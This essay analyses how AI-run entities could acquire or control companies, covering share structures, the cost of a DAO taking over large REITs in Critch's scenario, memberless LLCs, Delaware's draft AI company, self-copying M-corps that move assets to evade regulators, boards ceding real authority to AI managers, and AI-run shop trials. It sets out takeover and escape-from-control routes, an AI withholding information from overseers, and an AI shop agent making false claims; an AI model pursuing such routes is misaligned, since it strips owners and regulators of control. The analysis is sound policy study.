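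*Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership and Dual Class Equity* (Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis, 2000) describes three other arrangements that give an owner lasting control: shares with unequal votes, pyramids of companies, and cross-ownership, in which companies in a group own shares in one another. If founders' shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one, the founders can outvote everyone else with slightly more than 9 per cent of the shares. If the public's shares have no votes, the founders need hardly any shares. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel) says that owners with a small minority of the equity dominate some of the largest companies in the United States.

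Shares with unequal votes would usually obstruct an AI-run entity trying to buy control of a company, because the founders keep the high-vote shares and the public can buy only the low-vote ones. They would be more useful to an AI-run entity that founded its own companies. *A Comparative Analysis of Dual Class Share Structures* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) explains that owners whose voting power is separate from their economic stake can reduce that stake without losing control. The entity could therefore sell low-vote shares to human investors and expand with their money.

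In a pyramid, one company controls a second, which controls a third, and so on. Suppose an AI-run fund owns 51 per cent of company A, which owns 51 per cent of B, which owns 51 per cent of C, which owns 51 per cent of D, a manufacturer worth $100 billion. The fund chooses A's board, which decides how A votes at B, and the same process at B and C gives the fund control of D. But the fund's claim on D's profits is only 0.51^4, or about 6.8 per cent. If A, B and C have no debts or other assets, the fund's stake in A is worth about $6.8 billion.

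Outside investors would need to put in the rest, about $44 billion across A, B and C, without getting control of any of them. They would probably demand a lower price for that reason, and they might refuse to invest if they did not know who or what ran the fund.

Minority control shortens the timetable less than one might expect. The following figures are for AI-run entities that start with 1 per cent of wealth.

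| Share of wealth needed | Growth needed relative to everyone else | Time with a 10-point advantage | Time with a 50-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99-fold | 46 years | 9.2 years |
| 30% | 42-fold | 37 years | 7.5 years |
| 10% | 11-fold | 24 years | 4.8 years |
| 6.8% | 7.2-fold | 20 years | 3.9 years |

Reaching 6.8 per cent takes more than two-fifths as long as reaching 50 per cent, even though the target is less than a seventh as large, because exponential growth adds most of the wealth near the end. The bottom row also assumes that human investors would finance pyramids across the whole economy.

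### The price of the real estate companies

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a DAO that has done well in the stock market buys controlling shares in "many major real estate companies" between months 6 and 12. Critch doesn't name the companies or state a price. One way to estimate the price is to look at listed American real estate investment trusts (REITs), which are companies that own or finance property and pay out most of their income to shareholders.

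The shares of the ten largest REITs were worth about $787 billion in total at the end of May 2026, according to *REITWatch* (2026), a monthly report from the industry's trade association, Nareit. These companies own properties including warehouses, data centres, phone masts, shopping centres and homes for the elderly.

| Way of gaining control of all ten | Cost to the DAO |
|---|---|
| 51% of the shares at the market price | $401 billion |
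| 51% of the shares at 30% above the market price | $522 billion |
| 30% of the shares at the market price, with support from other shareholders | $236 billion |
| A four-tier pyramid, at the market price | $53 billion, plus $348 billion from outside investors |

A less ambitious DAO might buy control of residential landlords only, since it goes on to build homes. The 15 residential REITs in Nareit's index were worth $171 billion, so 51 per cent of each would cost about $87 billion. All listed REITs together were worth $1.66 trillion in July, according to Nareit's *REIT Industry Financial Snapshot* (2026). Buying 51 per cent of them would cost about $850 billion, close to the combined value of all the REIT takeovers Nareit lists since 2004, including pending ones.

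Buying these stakes on the stock exchange would be too slow. For example, 51 per cent of Prologis, a warehouse company worth $133 billion, would cost $68 billion, about the value of all its shares traded in 150 days. If the DAO bought a fifth of the shares traded each day, the purchase would take three years. Most American REITs' charters also forbid anyone to hold more than about a tenth of the shares without the board's consent, so the DAO would have to negotiate with each board.

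Negotiated takeovers can fit Critch's timetable. American Tower, which owns phone masts, announced its $10.3 billion purchase of the data centre company CoreSite on 15 November 2021 and completed it six weeks later. Prologis took less than four months to complete its $25.4 billion takeover of Duke Realty in 2022. One group can also do several deals at once. Between late January and early August 2022, funds run by Blackstone announced and completed takeovers of four REITs, three of them listed, for about $29.6 billion in total.

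A DAO less than a year old would lack Blackstone's record with investors and lenders, so it would have to find the money another way. If it earned $59,000 from each correct forecast, as in the earlier example, it would need 6.8 million correct forecasts to raise $401 billion. The DAOs in the story learn to predict the stock market by day 90, which leaves about nine months, so this one would have to make roughly 36,000 such trades every trading day. Far fewer stocks than that worldwide have $400 million of daily trading. A few very large bets could earn the money faster. If lenders put up four-fifths of the price, the DAO would need only $80 billion of its own, or about $17 billion to buy just the residential companies.

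## Legal forms through which an AI could hold assets and make contracts

To buy the real estate companies, the DAO in Critch's story would need both money and an owner to enter on the share register, and the law currently has no way to enter an AI system there. A legal person can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Human beings are natural persons, and companies are juristic persons, which exist because a state created them. An AI system is neither. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the present approach is to trace everything an AI system does to a legal person, and through that person to identifiable humans.

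Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed the terms. The parties to the contract are the people or companies that use the programs. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that AI can therefore take part in commerce without a new kind of legal personality. The difficulty arises when a program acts for no person or company, because then no one owes the money or owns the goods.

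A company is a legal person, so it can hold assets and make contracts where an AI cannot, but the most familiar kind, the corporation, reserves a role for humans. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites section 141(b) of Delaware's corporation statute, which requires every director to be a natural person. An AI therefore cannot sit on the board of a Delaware corporation, although the directors can follow its advice. The rules for a limited liability company (LLC) are looser. Its owners, called members, write an agreement on how to run it, and they do not need a board.

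### A company with no members

Bayern (2014), an essay by a law professor at Florida State University, proposed using this freedom to create a company that software controls and nobody owns. The procedure has four steps:

1. A person forms an LLC, files the usual papers and becomes its only member.
2. The member and the company enter into an operating agreement.
3. The agreement commits the company to act as a particular piece of software decides.
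4. The member withdraws, and the company carries on without members.

The LLC, not the software, is the legal person, but the software decides what the LLC does. If the software chooses to buy a warehouse, the LLC is listed as the owner in the land register and receives the rent. No human has a claim on the profits or can vote to replace the software.

The withdrawal is the most doubtful step because LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company that has no members for a set period, often 90 days. The plan therefore needs a state that lets the operating agreement override that rule.

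Some critics expect courts to block the result anyway. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) lists and rejects their reasons: the idea lies too far outside legal experience, judges will fear that robots could take over the world, and the law exists to promote human rights. A shorter piece for an Oxford University law blog (Bayern, 2019) asks what a court would gain by insisting on human members, since an LLC could have one member whose contract forbids any change to the agreement, or thousands who can act only unanimously. Bayern adds that a single permissive jurisdiction may be enough. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts generally judge a company's internal organisation by the law of the place that formed it, so a software-run company from one state could probably do business in the others.

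The example of the powerless members is hard to rebut, because courts routinely enforce agreements that restrict what owners can do. But even a powerless member would be useful to anyone trying to regain control. A court could order that member to act, and the member's creditors might be able to take over the ownership interest. Neither is possible if the LLC has no members. In both cases Bayern is predicting how judges would read statutes that legislators wrote with human owners in mind. A judge dealing with a software-run company that had done serious harm might read them differently.

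In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018), also a law professor, accepts Bayern's reading but considers the result dangerous. LoPucki uses "algorithmic entity" for a legal entity that no human controls. Such an entity would have a company's rights to own property, make contracts, hire lawyers and spend money on political campaigns. It could also form more companies and put other programs in charge of them. LoPucki expects these entities to be most successful in crime, because the police could not physically arrest them. A program could also trade and grow rich under a company's name without revealing that it was a program.

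LoPucki argues that four features of company law let software control companies and make this hard to restrict. Software can lawfully have sole control of American LLCs and of most kinds of company in most countries. A company can move quickly to another jurisdiction if its regulator becomes stricter. Governments, particularly in the US, don't know who controls the companies they register. States also compete for registrations, so a state that restricted software-run companies would lose business to states that didn't.

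Governments still know little about who controls companies. Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware and Wyoming require little more than a registered agent's details to form an LLC, and that the federal government has exempted US-created companies from reporting their owners. An anonymous LLC would still have to pass a bank's identity checks to open an account.

*Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation* lists Utah, Tennessee, Wyoming and New Hampshire among the states that had given DAOs a legal form by June 2025. Tennessee lets an LLC manage itself through smart contracts, and New Hampshire treats a registered DAO as a separate legal person with limited liability. Such a DAO can hold assets in its own name, which settles the question the Law Commission found unclear. Tokens can carry votes, and a program can control tokens as easily as a person can. But according to *Law at the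 Speed of AI*, legally recognised DAOs still need registration and human input.

### Laws against AI personhood

Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that legislators have introduced such bills in 12 states since 2022. Idaho's law came before ChatGPT and also covered animals, inanimate objects and the environment, which were the main subject of public debate at the time. The laws have little immediate effect because AI systems already had no legal rights. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood in future cases.

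Newer bills go further. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from owning any property, including land, bank accounts and digital assets. Any assets associated with an AI system would belong to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The bill would also void any appointment of an AI as a company officer, director or manager. The Missouri General Assembly's *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* contains nearly identical bans. It would also let courts "pierce the corporate veil" and make the people or companies behind an AI subsidiary answer for its liabilities if they had deliberately underfunded it to avoid paying for harm.

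In September 2026, AI Frontiers listed four laws as enacted. Neither bill was among them, although the Missouri bill was meant to apply from 28 August. In November, *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) still reported that "at least four" states had such laws. Ohio's bill will lapse at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes it first.

AI Frontiers points out a gap in the enacted laws. They prevent an AI from being a legal person, but they don't address whether an AI may manage a company, which is already a legal person. Bayern's LLC relies on that distinction, so a ban on AI personhood would probably not affect it. Utah and Tennessee both deny personhood to AI but recognise organisations managed by smart contracts.

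The Ohio and Missouri bills would close part of the gap by voiding any appointment of an AI as manager. They might not apply to a company formed in another state, because that state's law normally determines who may manage it. They also would not cover a human manager who simply carried out an AI's instructions.

### Delaware's proposed AI company

Delaware officials want to allow what Ohio's bill would forbid. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). AICs could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials can exempt participants from some rules.

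Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member, which could not be another AIC. The member would appoint an AI agent as manager. The draft's definition of a member includes individuals, but only organisations formed in Delaware could apply to the sandbox, so an individual would first have to set one up. The applicant would also have to name a person as its contact with the state.

An AIC would dissolve if it lost its member, and its operating agreement could not change that. This rule would prevent the last step of Bayern's plan. However, the draft does not require a human to own the Delaware company that serves as the member, so a software-controlled LLC could in principle apply. A committee of officials, lawyers and technologists would have to approve the application.

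The AI agent would run the AIC's business and record every action it took. The AIC could do anything needed to pursue the purpose its member had declared, except banking, so with a suitable purpose it could presumably buy shares in other companies. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) write in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that an AIC could sue at the agent's direction, but under the June draft only the member could bring a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights.

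The draft also deals with the problem of what a program knows and intends. The law would presume that the agent knew anything it could work out from its training and abilities, and that it intended its actions and any consequences a prudent person would have foreseen.

The member would not normally have to pay the AIC's debts. Spotlight Delaware reports that the principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, described this protection as the incentive to take part. The member could lose the protection by leaving the AIC with too little capital, using it to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, or letting it do business that the member should have known was outside its declared purpose.

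To have enough capital, an AIC would need assets worth more than the sum of its debts and a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State. It would also need to hold at least that minimum in cash. If the minimum were $100,000, an AIC with debts of $1 million would need more than $1.1 million in assets, including $100,000 in cash. The member would have to keep adding money to meet this test, and unpaid creditors could enforce that duty. Read literally, the duty could make the member cover losses that limited liability is supposed to protect members from. A court might have to decide which provision prevailed.

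The Secretary of State could immediately suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to believe it was breaking the law or harming the state's interests. The participant could appeal to the sandbox committee but no further. Applicants would have to swear that they could terminate their AI agent. A test could last up to 24 months, and the sandbox would close after 30 months.

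These rules would keep AICs from multiplying as quickly as Critch's DAOs. The committee would have 30 days, with possible extensions, to decide on an application, and an owner would have to apply separately for each new use. A member could sell an AIC only as a whole, so an AIC could not raise money by selling some of its shares to the public, as companies in a pyramid do.

In mid-November 2026, the bill still had no sponsor to introduce it, and Spotlight Delaware reports that a state representative on the working group did not expect the legislature to consider it until 2027. To pass, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. The legislature has yet to vote on the draft. Markovic (2026) writes in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* that it has cleared a legislative subcommittee, but the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) describes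 the sandbox subcommittee as one of its own.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that autonomous commerce is already possible, and that if it has no legal way to operate, it will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. An AIC would at least give an injured customer a named company to sue, with some money to pay damages. But anyone who disliked the supervision could still have software control an ordinary LLC, so the sandbox would mainly attract those who wanted its protection or its exemptions.

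Delaware also has a financial interest in the plan, of the kind LoPucki warned about. According to Spotlight Delaware, taxes and fees on companies bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit". Stan notes that Patibanda-Sanchez, as Secretary of State, would run the programme, and that Nay founded Norm Ai, the firm leading its development. Quinn adds that many of the records that companies submit would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law. Outsiders would therefore depend heavily on the committee's reports to judge whether the trial had worked.

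### Digital certificates for AI-run companies

Arbel and colleagues propose a different kind of company for AI to run, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, to help establish which AI did what. A single user request may set many agents to work, some from different developers and some lasting only seconds. If one of them breaks into a neighbour's network, a court needs to find a responsible human. It may also need to identify the group of agents that pursued the goal, because a penalty can deter only a system that stands to lose something.

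Humans would own every A-corp. A public register would name them, and a change of owner would take effect only when the register recorded it. The owner would give an AI manager a digital certificate with a secret key for signing contracts and payments. The manager could also issue tokens with narrower powers. One agent's token might allow purchases of up to $100, while another's might allow it only to read network settings. A bank would check the token without knowing which copy of which AI model had presented it. An action would count as the A-corp's own if it had a valid certificate, and would otherwise have no legal effect.

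The company would also hold the money and computing power its AI manager needed. Arbel and colleagues reason that a manager with its own goals would try to avoid fines and would share authority only with agents that had the same goals. Badly run A-corps would waste their resources and disappear. Two of those colleagues, Goldstein and Salib, have argued elsewhere that giving AI some rights could make humans safer.

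Software companies already use keys and tokens of this kind to protect email accounts and bank transfers, so the technical part of the proposal is plausible. The argument about incentives is untested. If it is correct, the surviving A-corps would be good at accumulating resources, which is how the DAOs in the flash economy become dangerous.

An owner who gave an AI the master key could lose control of the company while the register still named them as its owner. The AI could go on signing payments until someone cancelled its certificate and the banks stopped accepting it. An A-corp law would therefore need to give owners a quick way to replace the key without the AI's help.

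Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for A-corps, partly to encourage people to use them, but would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. *From Slaves to Synths?* is more sceptical of giving AI limited liability, because companies already use it to take risks at other people's expense. If a self-driving car were its own legal person, for instance, the manufacturer could argue that the car, which might own nothing, should pay for an accident.

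### Companies that copy themselves

Hoel and Aguirre oppose companies run entirely by AI, which they call machine corporations or M-corps. Hoel works at Bicameral Labs and Aguirre at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. Hoel (2026) argues in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* that companies have acquired many of a person's rights over several centuries, and that an AI running a company would be able to use them all. For example, American companies can spend money to influence elections, so an AI running one could too.

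The warning about self-copying companies also comes from their paper. In a scenario that Markovic summarises, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already permits DAOs, and do business in the US or the EU. When regulators pursue one of them, the group files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them. Human managers could try the same thing, but they would risk prison and would have to find people to run each new company, whereas an M-corp can run another copy of its software.

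The threat of prison also affects ordinary decisions to break the law. Suppose a breach would earn $1 million and carries a 10 per cent chance of a $5 million fine. The expected fine is $500,000, so the breach pays on average. A human manager might still hold back for fear of prison, but an M-corp would only have to consider the fine.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) treats AI-run corporations as less of a concern because governments create companies and can dissolve them. However, dissolving a company achieves little if its money has already moved to another company and its software has been copied there. How much this weakens the argument depends on what the company owns. Stablecoins and rented computing power can move abroad in minutes, but buildings cannot, and ordinary American shares remain on the books of a US depository. Creditors can often ask a court to reverse a transfer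 that a debtor made to avoid paying them. A group of M-corps that had bought American real estate companies would therefore be much easier to pursue than one that held only digital assets.

Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons keep control of AI systems. According to Markovic, this would mean that a known person must actually control each company and answer for its actions. Hoel and Aguirre also want a national register linking each AI agent to a human supervisor, a ban on AI reasoning that people cannot read, and anti-money-laundering rules that would cut M-corps off from banks. They concede they have not worked out how far a country could restrict companies formed elsewhere, or how to stop people from taking money to pose as the accountable human. The second problem is serious, because a paid stand-in could satisfy a rule that only requires a person's name on a form while the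 AI made every decision.

California already has a narrower rule. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend against a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. The rule helps a victim who can find such a defendant but does not guarantee that the defendant can pay.

Owners could also use many companies to limit what they pay for harm. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) presents a paper by Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, on who bears the cost when an AI entity causes harm. Because these entities cost almost nothing to create, an owner can divide one business among many of them and put little money in each. Suppose a business holds $10 million and causes $10 million of damage in an accident. A single company could pay in full. If the owner had divided the business and its money equally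 among 100 companies, the one that caused the accident would have only $100,000, and the victims would recover 1 per cent of their loss.

Zucca also worries that many entities may run on the same AI model. One defect could then cause harm at all of them on the same day, so insurers could not rely on only a few making claims at once. Ordinary capital rules are poorly suited to this risk. European regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5 per cent of years. If a shared failure is rarer than that and would cause losses many times a company's capital, the company gains almost nothing by preventing it. Zucca would combine the liabilities of entities under common control and make the developer of a defective model pay for the harm, with capital set aside for the purpose.

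Delaware's draft sets capital requirements for each AIC separately and has no rule that combines the liabilities of AICs with the same owner. The sandbox committee could refuse to approve a hundred AICs for one owner. But Patibanda-Sanchez has said that the state wants to move AICs out of the sandbox and into its ordinary laws if the trial goes well. Owners might then be able to form as many AICs as they could fund, unless the legislature added a rule like Zucca's.

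### Which kinds of AI-run entity each form permits

| Legal form | Human-owned company that an AI manages | Entity with no human owner | AI holds title itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Delaware corporation | Only with humans on the board | Only if an ownerless entity holds its shares | No |
| Ordinary LLC | Yes | Disputed, by Bayern's route | No |
| DAO under a state statute | Yes, if people hold the tokens | Unclear | No |
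| Delaware AIC (draft bill) | Yes | Only if its member is itself ownerless | No |
| A-corp (academic proposal) | Yes | No | No |
| Argentine non-human corporation (bill before Congress) | Yes | Yes, with a human representative for some acts | No, on Stanciuc's account |

The Ohio and Missouri bills would change the first column, because an AI could no longer serve as a manager. They would change little in the second column, except for ownerless companies that had formally appointed an AI to run them.

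The safest legal form for an AI-run entity trying to buy a real estate company at the end of 2026 would be an ordinary LLC with a human member. Sellers and banks would know whom they were dealing with, and no court would have to accept a new theory of company law. The LLC would hold title to everything the AI bought, but the member would own the LLC and could dismiss the AI at any time unless the operating agreement prevented it.

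## How AI comes to control companies that people still own

Delegation can put a company under AI control without changing who owns its shares. Buying just over half the shares of the ten largest American REITs would cost the DAO in Critch's story about $401 billion. Each REIT's board could instead pass a resolution letting an AI system manage the company, for the price of a software contract.

Formally, boards could take back the power they delegate to AI as quickly as they gave it. The delegation becomes a lasting transfer of control only if owners and directors lose the ability to overrule the AI or stop using that ability.

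### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. For example, shareholders have the right to choose the board, but the top executives may dominate it, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

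Their model has a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as a manager, who must choose among several projects. Each tries to find out what the projects would pay. The board succeeds with probability E and then picks the project it likes best, which earns it a profit of B. If the board learns nothing but the manager is informed, which the manager is with probability e, the board does best to accept the manager's proposal, because a blind choice could be disastrous. The manager's favourite project earns the board αB on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests match. Before the cost of investigating, the board's expected profit is

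E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

The manager has real authority in the second case, which occurs with probability (1 − E) × e.

Suppose an AI manager is informed 90 per cent of the time, α is 0.8, and the board investigates enough to be informed half the time. The board then expects to earn 0.86B per decision, and the AI in effect makes 45 per cent of the decisions. If the board stops investigating, it expects only 0.72B per decision, and the AI's share rises to 90 per cent. But if stopping lets the company make 20 per cent more decisions a year, the board expects to earn slightly more overall, since 1.2 × 0.72 is 0.864. The board would then have a reason to stop investigating even if the AI never deceived or pressured it.

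A better AI also makes checking less worthwhile. In the model, the board's gain from being informed is (1 − αe)B, which is 0.28B with the figures above. If α and e both rise to 0.95, the gain falls to about 0.10B. Cutting back on reviews is then sensible if the board has judged α correctly, but reviews are one of the main ways to find out what α is.

Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that shift real authority to a subordinate while the superior keeps the formal right to decide. A superior with too many subordinates can't learn enough about each one's work. When a decision is urgent, the superior has less time to investigate and is more likely to approve it unexamined. When several owners share the profits, each gains only part of the benefit of checking and may leave the work to the others. A board supervising an AI that made thousands of decisions a day would probably face all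 of these conditions.

Owners can also let an AI manager act first and intervene later, at some cost. If replacing the AI would disrupt the company's work and cost $50 million, the owners would put up with bad decisions that cost them less than that. The cost of replacing it would probably rise as experienced human managers left and suppliers connected their own systems to the AI. The owners could keep all their legal rights but find them worth using less and less often.

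The model leaves out the worst outcomes because it assumes that the agent's favourite project is worth something to the board. It does show that a subordinate whose goals differ enough from a superior's may do better by withholding information, since an informed superior overrules more often. An AI manager with goals of its own would have the same reason to withhold information from its board.

Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by the AI agent Luna, was a small example of divided authority in August 2026. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that Luna repeatedly warned a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, then recommended dismissal. People at Andon Labs had formal authority, since they reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had less real authority than the headlines implied. According to Stan (2026), in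 *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder.

### Why a loyal company might stop serving its owners

In Critch's slow stories, people still own the automated companies at the end, but the companies no longer benefit them. Paul Christiano challenged this in 2021 in the comments on Critch's essay. Critch had described companies that in effect maximise production. Christiano asked why a company would do that if its AI systems were aligned with its shareholders, meaning that they tried to do what the shareholders wanted. An aligned company would also automate and trade with other automated companies, but it would use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. Christiano could not see when a loyal chief executive would decide to stop benefiting the shareholders, and asked why one that foresaw a catastrophe would not simply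 discuss it with the board.

Critch replied that by then the board would have given up such discussions. At first the directors meet regularly with the automated chief executive and correct its course. The board then finds that these "alignment check-ins" make the company slower than its rivals, and tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch cites competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals, as one reason.

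Christiano considered this chief executive misaligned. A system that keeps its directors happy with each decision while drifting away from what they really want is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. An AI that takes people's property and refuses to return it is not loyal, even if daily supervision would have stopped it.

Critch and Christiano disagreed partly about how aligned the AI systems in the story were. Critch thought alignment could slip a little with each concession, and warned against treating "very close to 1" as 1. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself 10,000 times gives about 0.37, and a million times gives almost zero. This describes a company only if small errors multiply and nobody corrects them. Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees but still thought the systems in the story had very little of it.

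They also disagreed about how much competition would hurt a company that kept serving people. Christiano estimated that someone who saved 95 per cent of their income when the average was 99 per cent would lose about half their share of the world's wealth while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens Christiano's case. Critch agreed that supporting humans costs little in the long run, but believed that entities that ignored human values would have a larger advantage early on.

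Critch explained that early advantage by arguing that groups with one simple goal, such as gaining power, can cooperate more easily than groups with many goals. Other groups would then copy or invest in them to keep up. Christiano replied that the companies in the story compete with one another. An American manufacturer that shared its methods freely with Chinese rivals would lose business, so he found it unclear why production-minded companies would cooperate better than their home countries. Critch answered that two companies could still agree to charge each other less if both gained. This shows that some cooperation is possible, but not that these companies would be better at it than anyone else.

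Several other researchers mostly sided with Christiano. Vanessa Kosoy suggested that people with loyal AI systems could ask them to design better ways to cooperate. Another commenter asked why the automated chief executives would not propose an agreement themselves. Carl Shulman argued that governments regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and that honest AI advisers would warn leaders in time. He also thought the powers that control most of the world economy were few enough to reach a bargain. Critch still saw at least a 10 per cent chance that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out.

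Critch's argument depends on check-ins slowing a company substantially and being hard to replace. A board could ask for a short monthly report, or require approval only for decisions above a certain size, and neither would slow the company much. Critch doesn't estimate how much faster a company would be without the meetings. In the example based on Aghion and Tirole's model, making a fifth more decisions is enough to justify dropping the checks, but only because an unchecked decision there is merely less profitable than a checked one. If one unchecked decision in a thousand could destroy the company, the gain in speed would have to be far larger.

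Christiano and those who agreed with him assume AI systems loyal enough to warn a board of dangers even after it has told them to stop holding meetings. Even if a less loyal system counts as misaligned, companies might still use it, because the board in Critch's version is satisfied with each result it sees. Christiano and the others also don't show that loyal systems could make rival companies or governments keep an agreement. An adviser can explain why a bargain would benefit both sides, but each side may still fear that the other will cheat.

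If Christiano is right, AI systems could manage almost every company in the world while the profits still went to human shareholders and boards could still change course. That economy would be AI-run by the definition used here, but people would not necessarily have lost power. In Critch's version, the danger begins when the owners want a change and the AI does not make it.

### Votes and trades that already happen by default

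Shareholders delegated decisions long before AI managers existed. Someone who saves through a pension or an index fund usually has a claim on the fund, while the fund's manager votes the shares. The manager may rely on a proxy adviser, a firm that recommends how to vote at shareholder meetings. The two largest are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis.

Some of this voting is already automatic. In a practice known as robovoting, a client has the adviser's system fill in its ballots according to a chosen policy and submit them unless someone changes them before the deadline. The client keeps formal authority over every vote, but the adviser often has the real authority on routine items because the client has so many proposals to review. If a fund votes on ten proposals at each of 3,000 companies and employs 20 people to review them, each person has 1,500 proposals, mostly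 within a few months in spring.

In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm replaced its outside proxy advisers for American companies with an internal AI system called Proxy IQ. The system analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to the bank's portfolio managers. Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser, has said it will stop issuing a single standard set of recommendations in 2027 and instead help each client apply its own policy. That change could spread influence over shareholder votes more widely, or concentrate it if many clients' policies run on the same AI model.

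Small shareholders can also delegate their votes. In 2025 ExxonMobil introduced a programme that lets them give a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends. They can opt out or override the instruction for a particular meeting, but those who forget about it continue to support whatever the board proposes, whether a human or an AI wrote the proposal.

A trusted voting adviser could have as much influence over an election as a large shareholder. In the earlier example, a fund with 30 per cent of a company's shares needed only three of the 35 votes that others cast. If the holders of 30 per cent followed an AI system's recommendations by default, the system would have the same influence without buying a share. But it could easily lose that influence, because a proposal to replace the whole board would attract attention and clients could change their votes until the deadline.

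Trading software has even more freedom, because it acts faster than anyone can review its decisions. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $440 million. Staff had the right to shut it down, but they did not know which part was failing, and one attempted repair made the problem worse. The software had real authority over the firm's trading without any intelligence or intent, and the firm's owners bore the loss.

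A few boards have also given AI a seat. International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, appointed the AI system Aiden Insight as a non-voting observer in 2024. In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced that its board would include the AI system SKAI as a voting member. Several human directors can still outvote one AI, and an AI that writes the briefing papers for every meeting might well have more real authority than one with a vote.

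### AI agents in charge of small businesses

The flash economy requires AI systems that can find customers, make deals and earn money without help. Experiments since 2025 have tested these abilities with real money, though on a very small scale.

The best-known trial of an AI running a business began in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop there for about a month. The shop had a mini-fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment, according to *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026). The AI lost money, and The Decoder reports that employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value.

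The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, gave the AI software to track customers, and added machines in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. A similar machine at the Wall Street Journal did much worse. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that it gave goods away and ended with a loss of more than $1,000 after journalists set out to manipulate it. A DAO negotiating with companies all over the world would meet many people who also wanted to manipulate it and had more to gain from doing so.

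People also did the physical work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines at the offices of AI and related companies. AI agents chose the products, prices and suppliers, and could pay Andon Labs for help with jobs such as restocking. This is similar to Critch's story, in which the DAOs hire existing companies to build things for them.

AI models do much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs an imaginary vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers by email, negotiate prices, and cope with late deliveries, dishonest sellers and demands for refunds. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,514.70 over five runs, about 31 times the starting balance. The best score had been rising by about $822 a month.

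If it continued, a 31-fold increase in a year would be enough to transfer wealth very quickly, but a vending machine can't use much capital. An owner who put $15,000 into the same machine would not have $465,000 a year later. To keep growing at that rate, an AI would have to open new businesses and make them profitable.

Andon Labs tried larger businesses in April 2026, when it opened Andon Market and a café in Stockholm. In each business, a lead agent acts as chief executive and directs other agents that handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics (Fortune, 2026). *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that both were still losing money in September, partly because of high rents and the wages of human staff. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many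 days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

PYMNTS reports that Luna also made false statements about its own shop. It told a journalist the shop sold tea, and it claimed to have signed the lease. Mistakes like these matter more in a business that makes its money from deals, because a company that relied on an AI broker's false statement might be able to cancel the contract or sue whoever was behind the broker.

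### Fifteen companies in 77 hours

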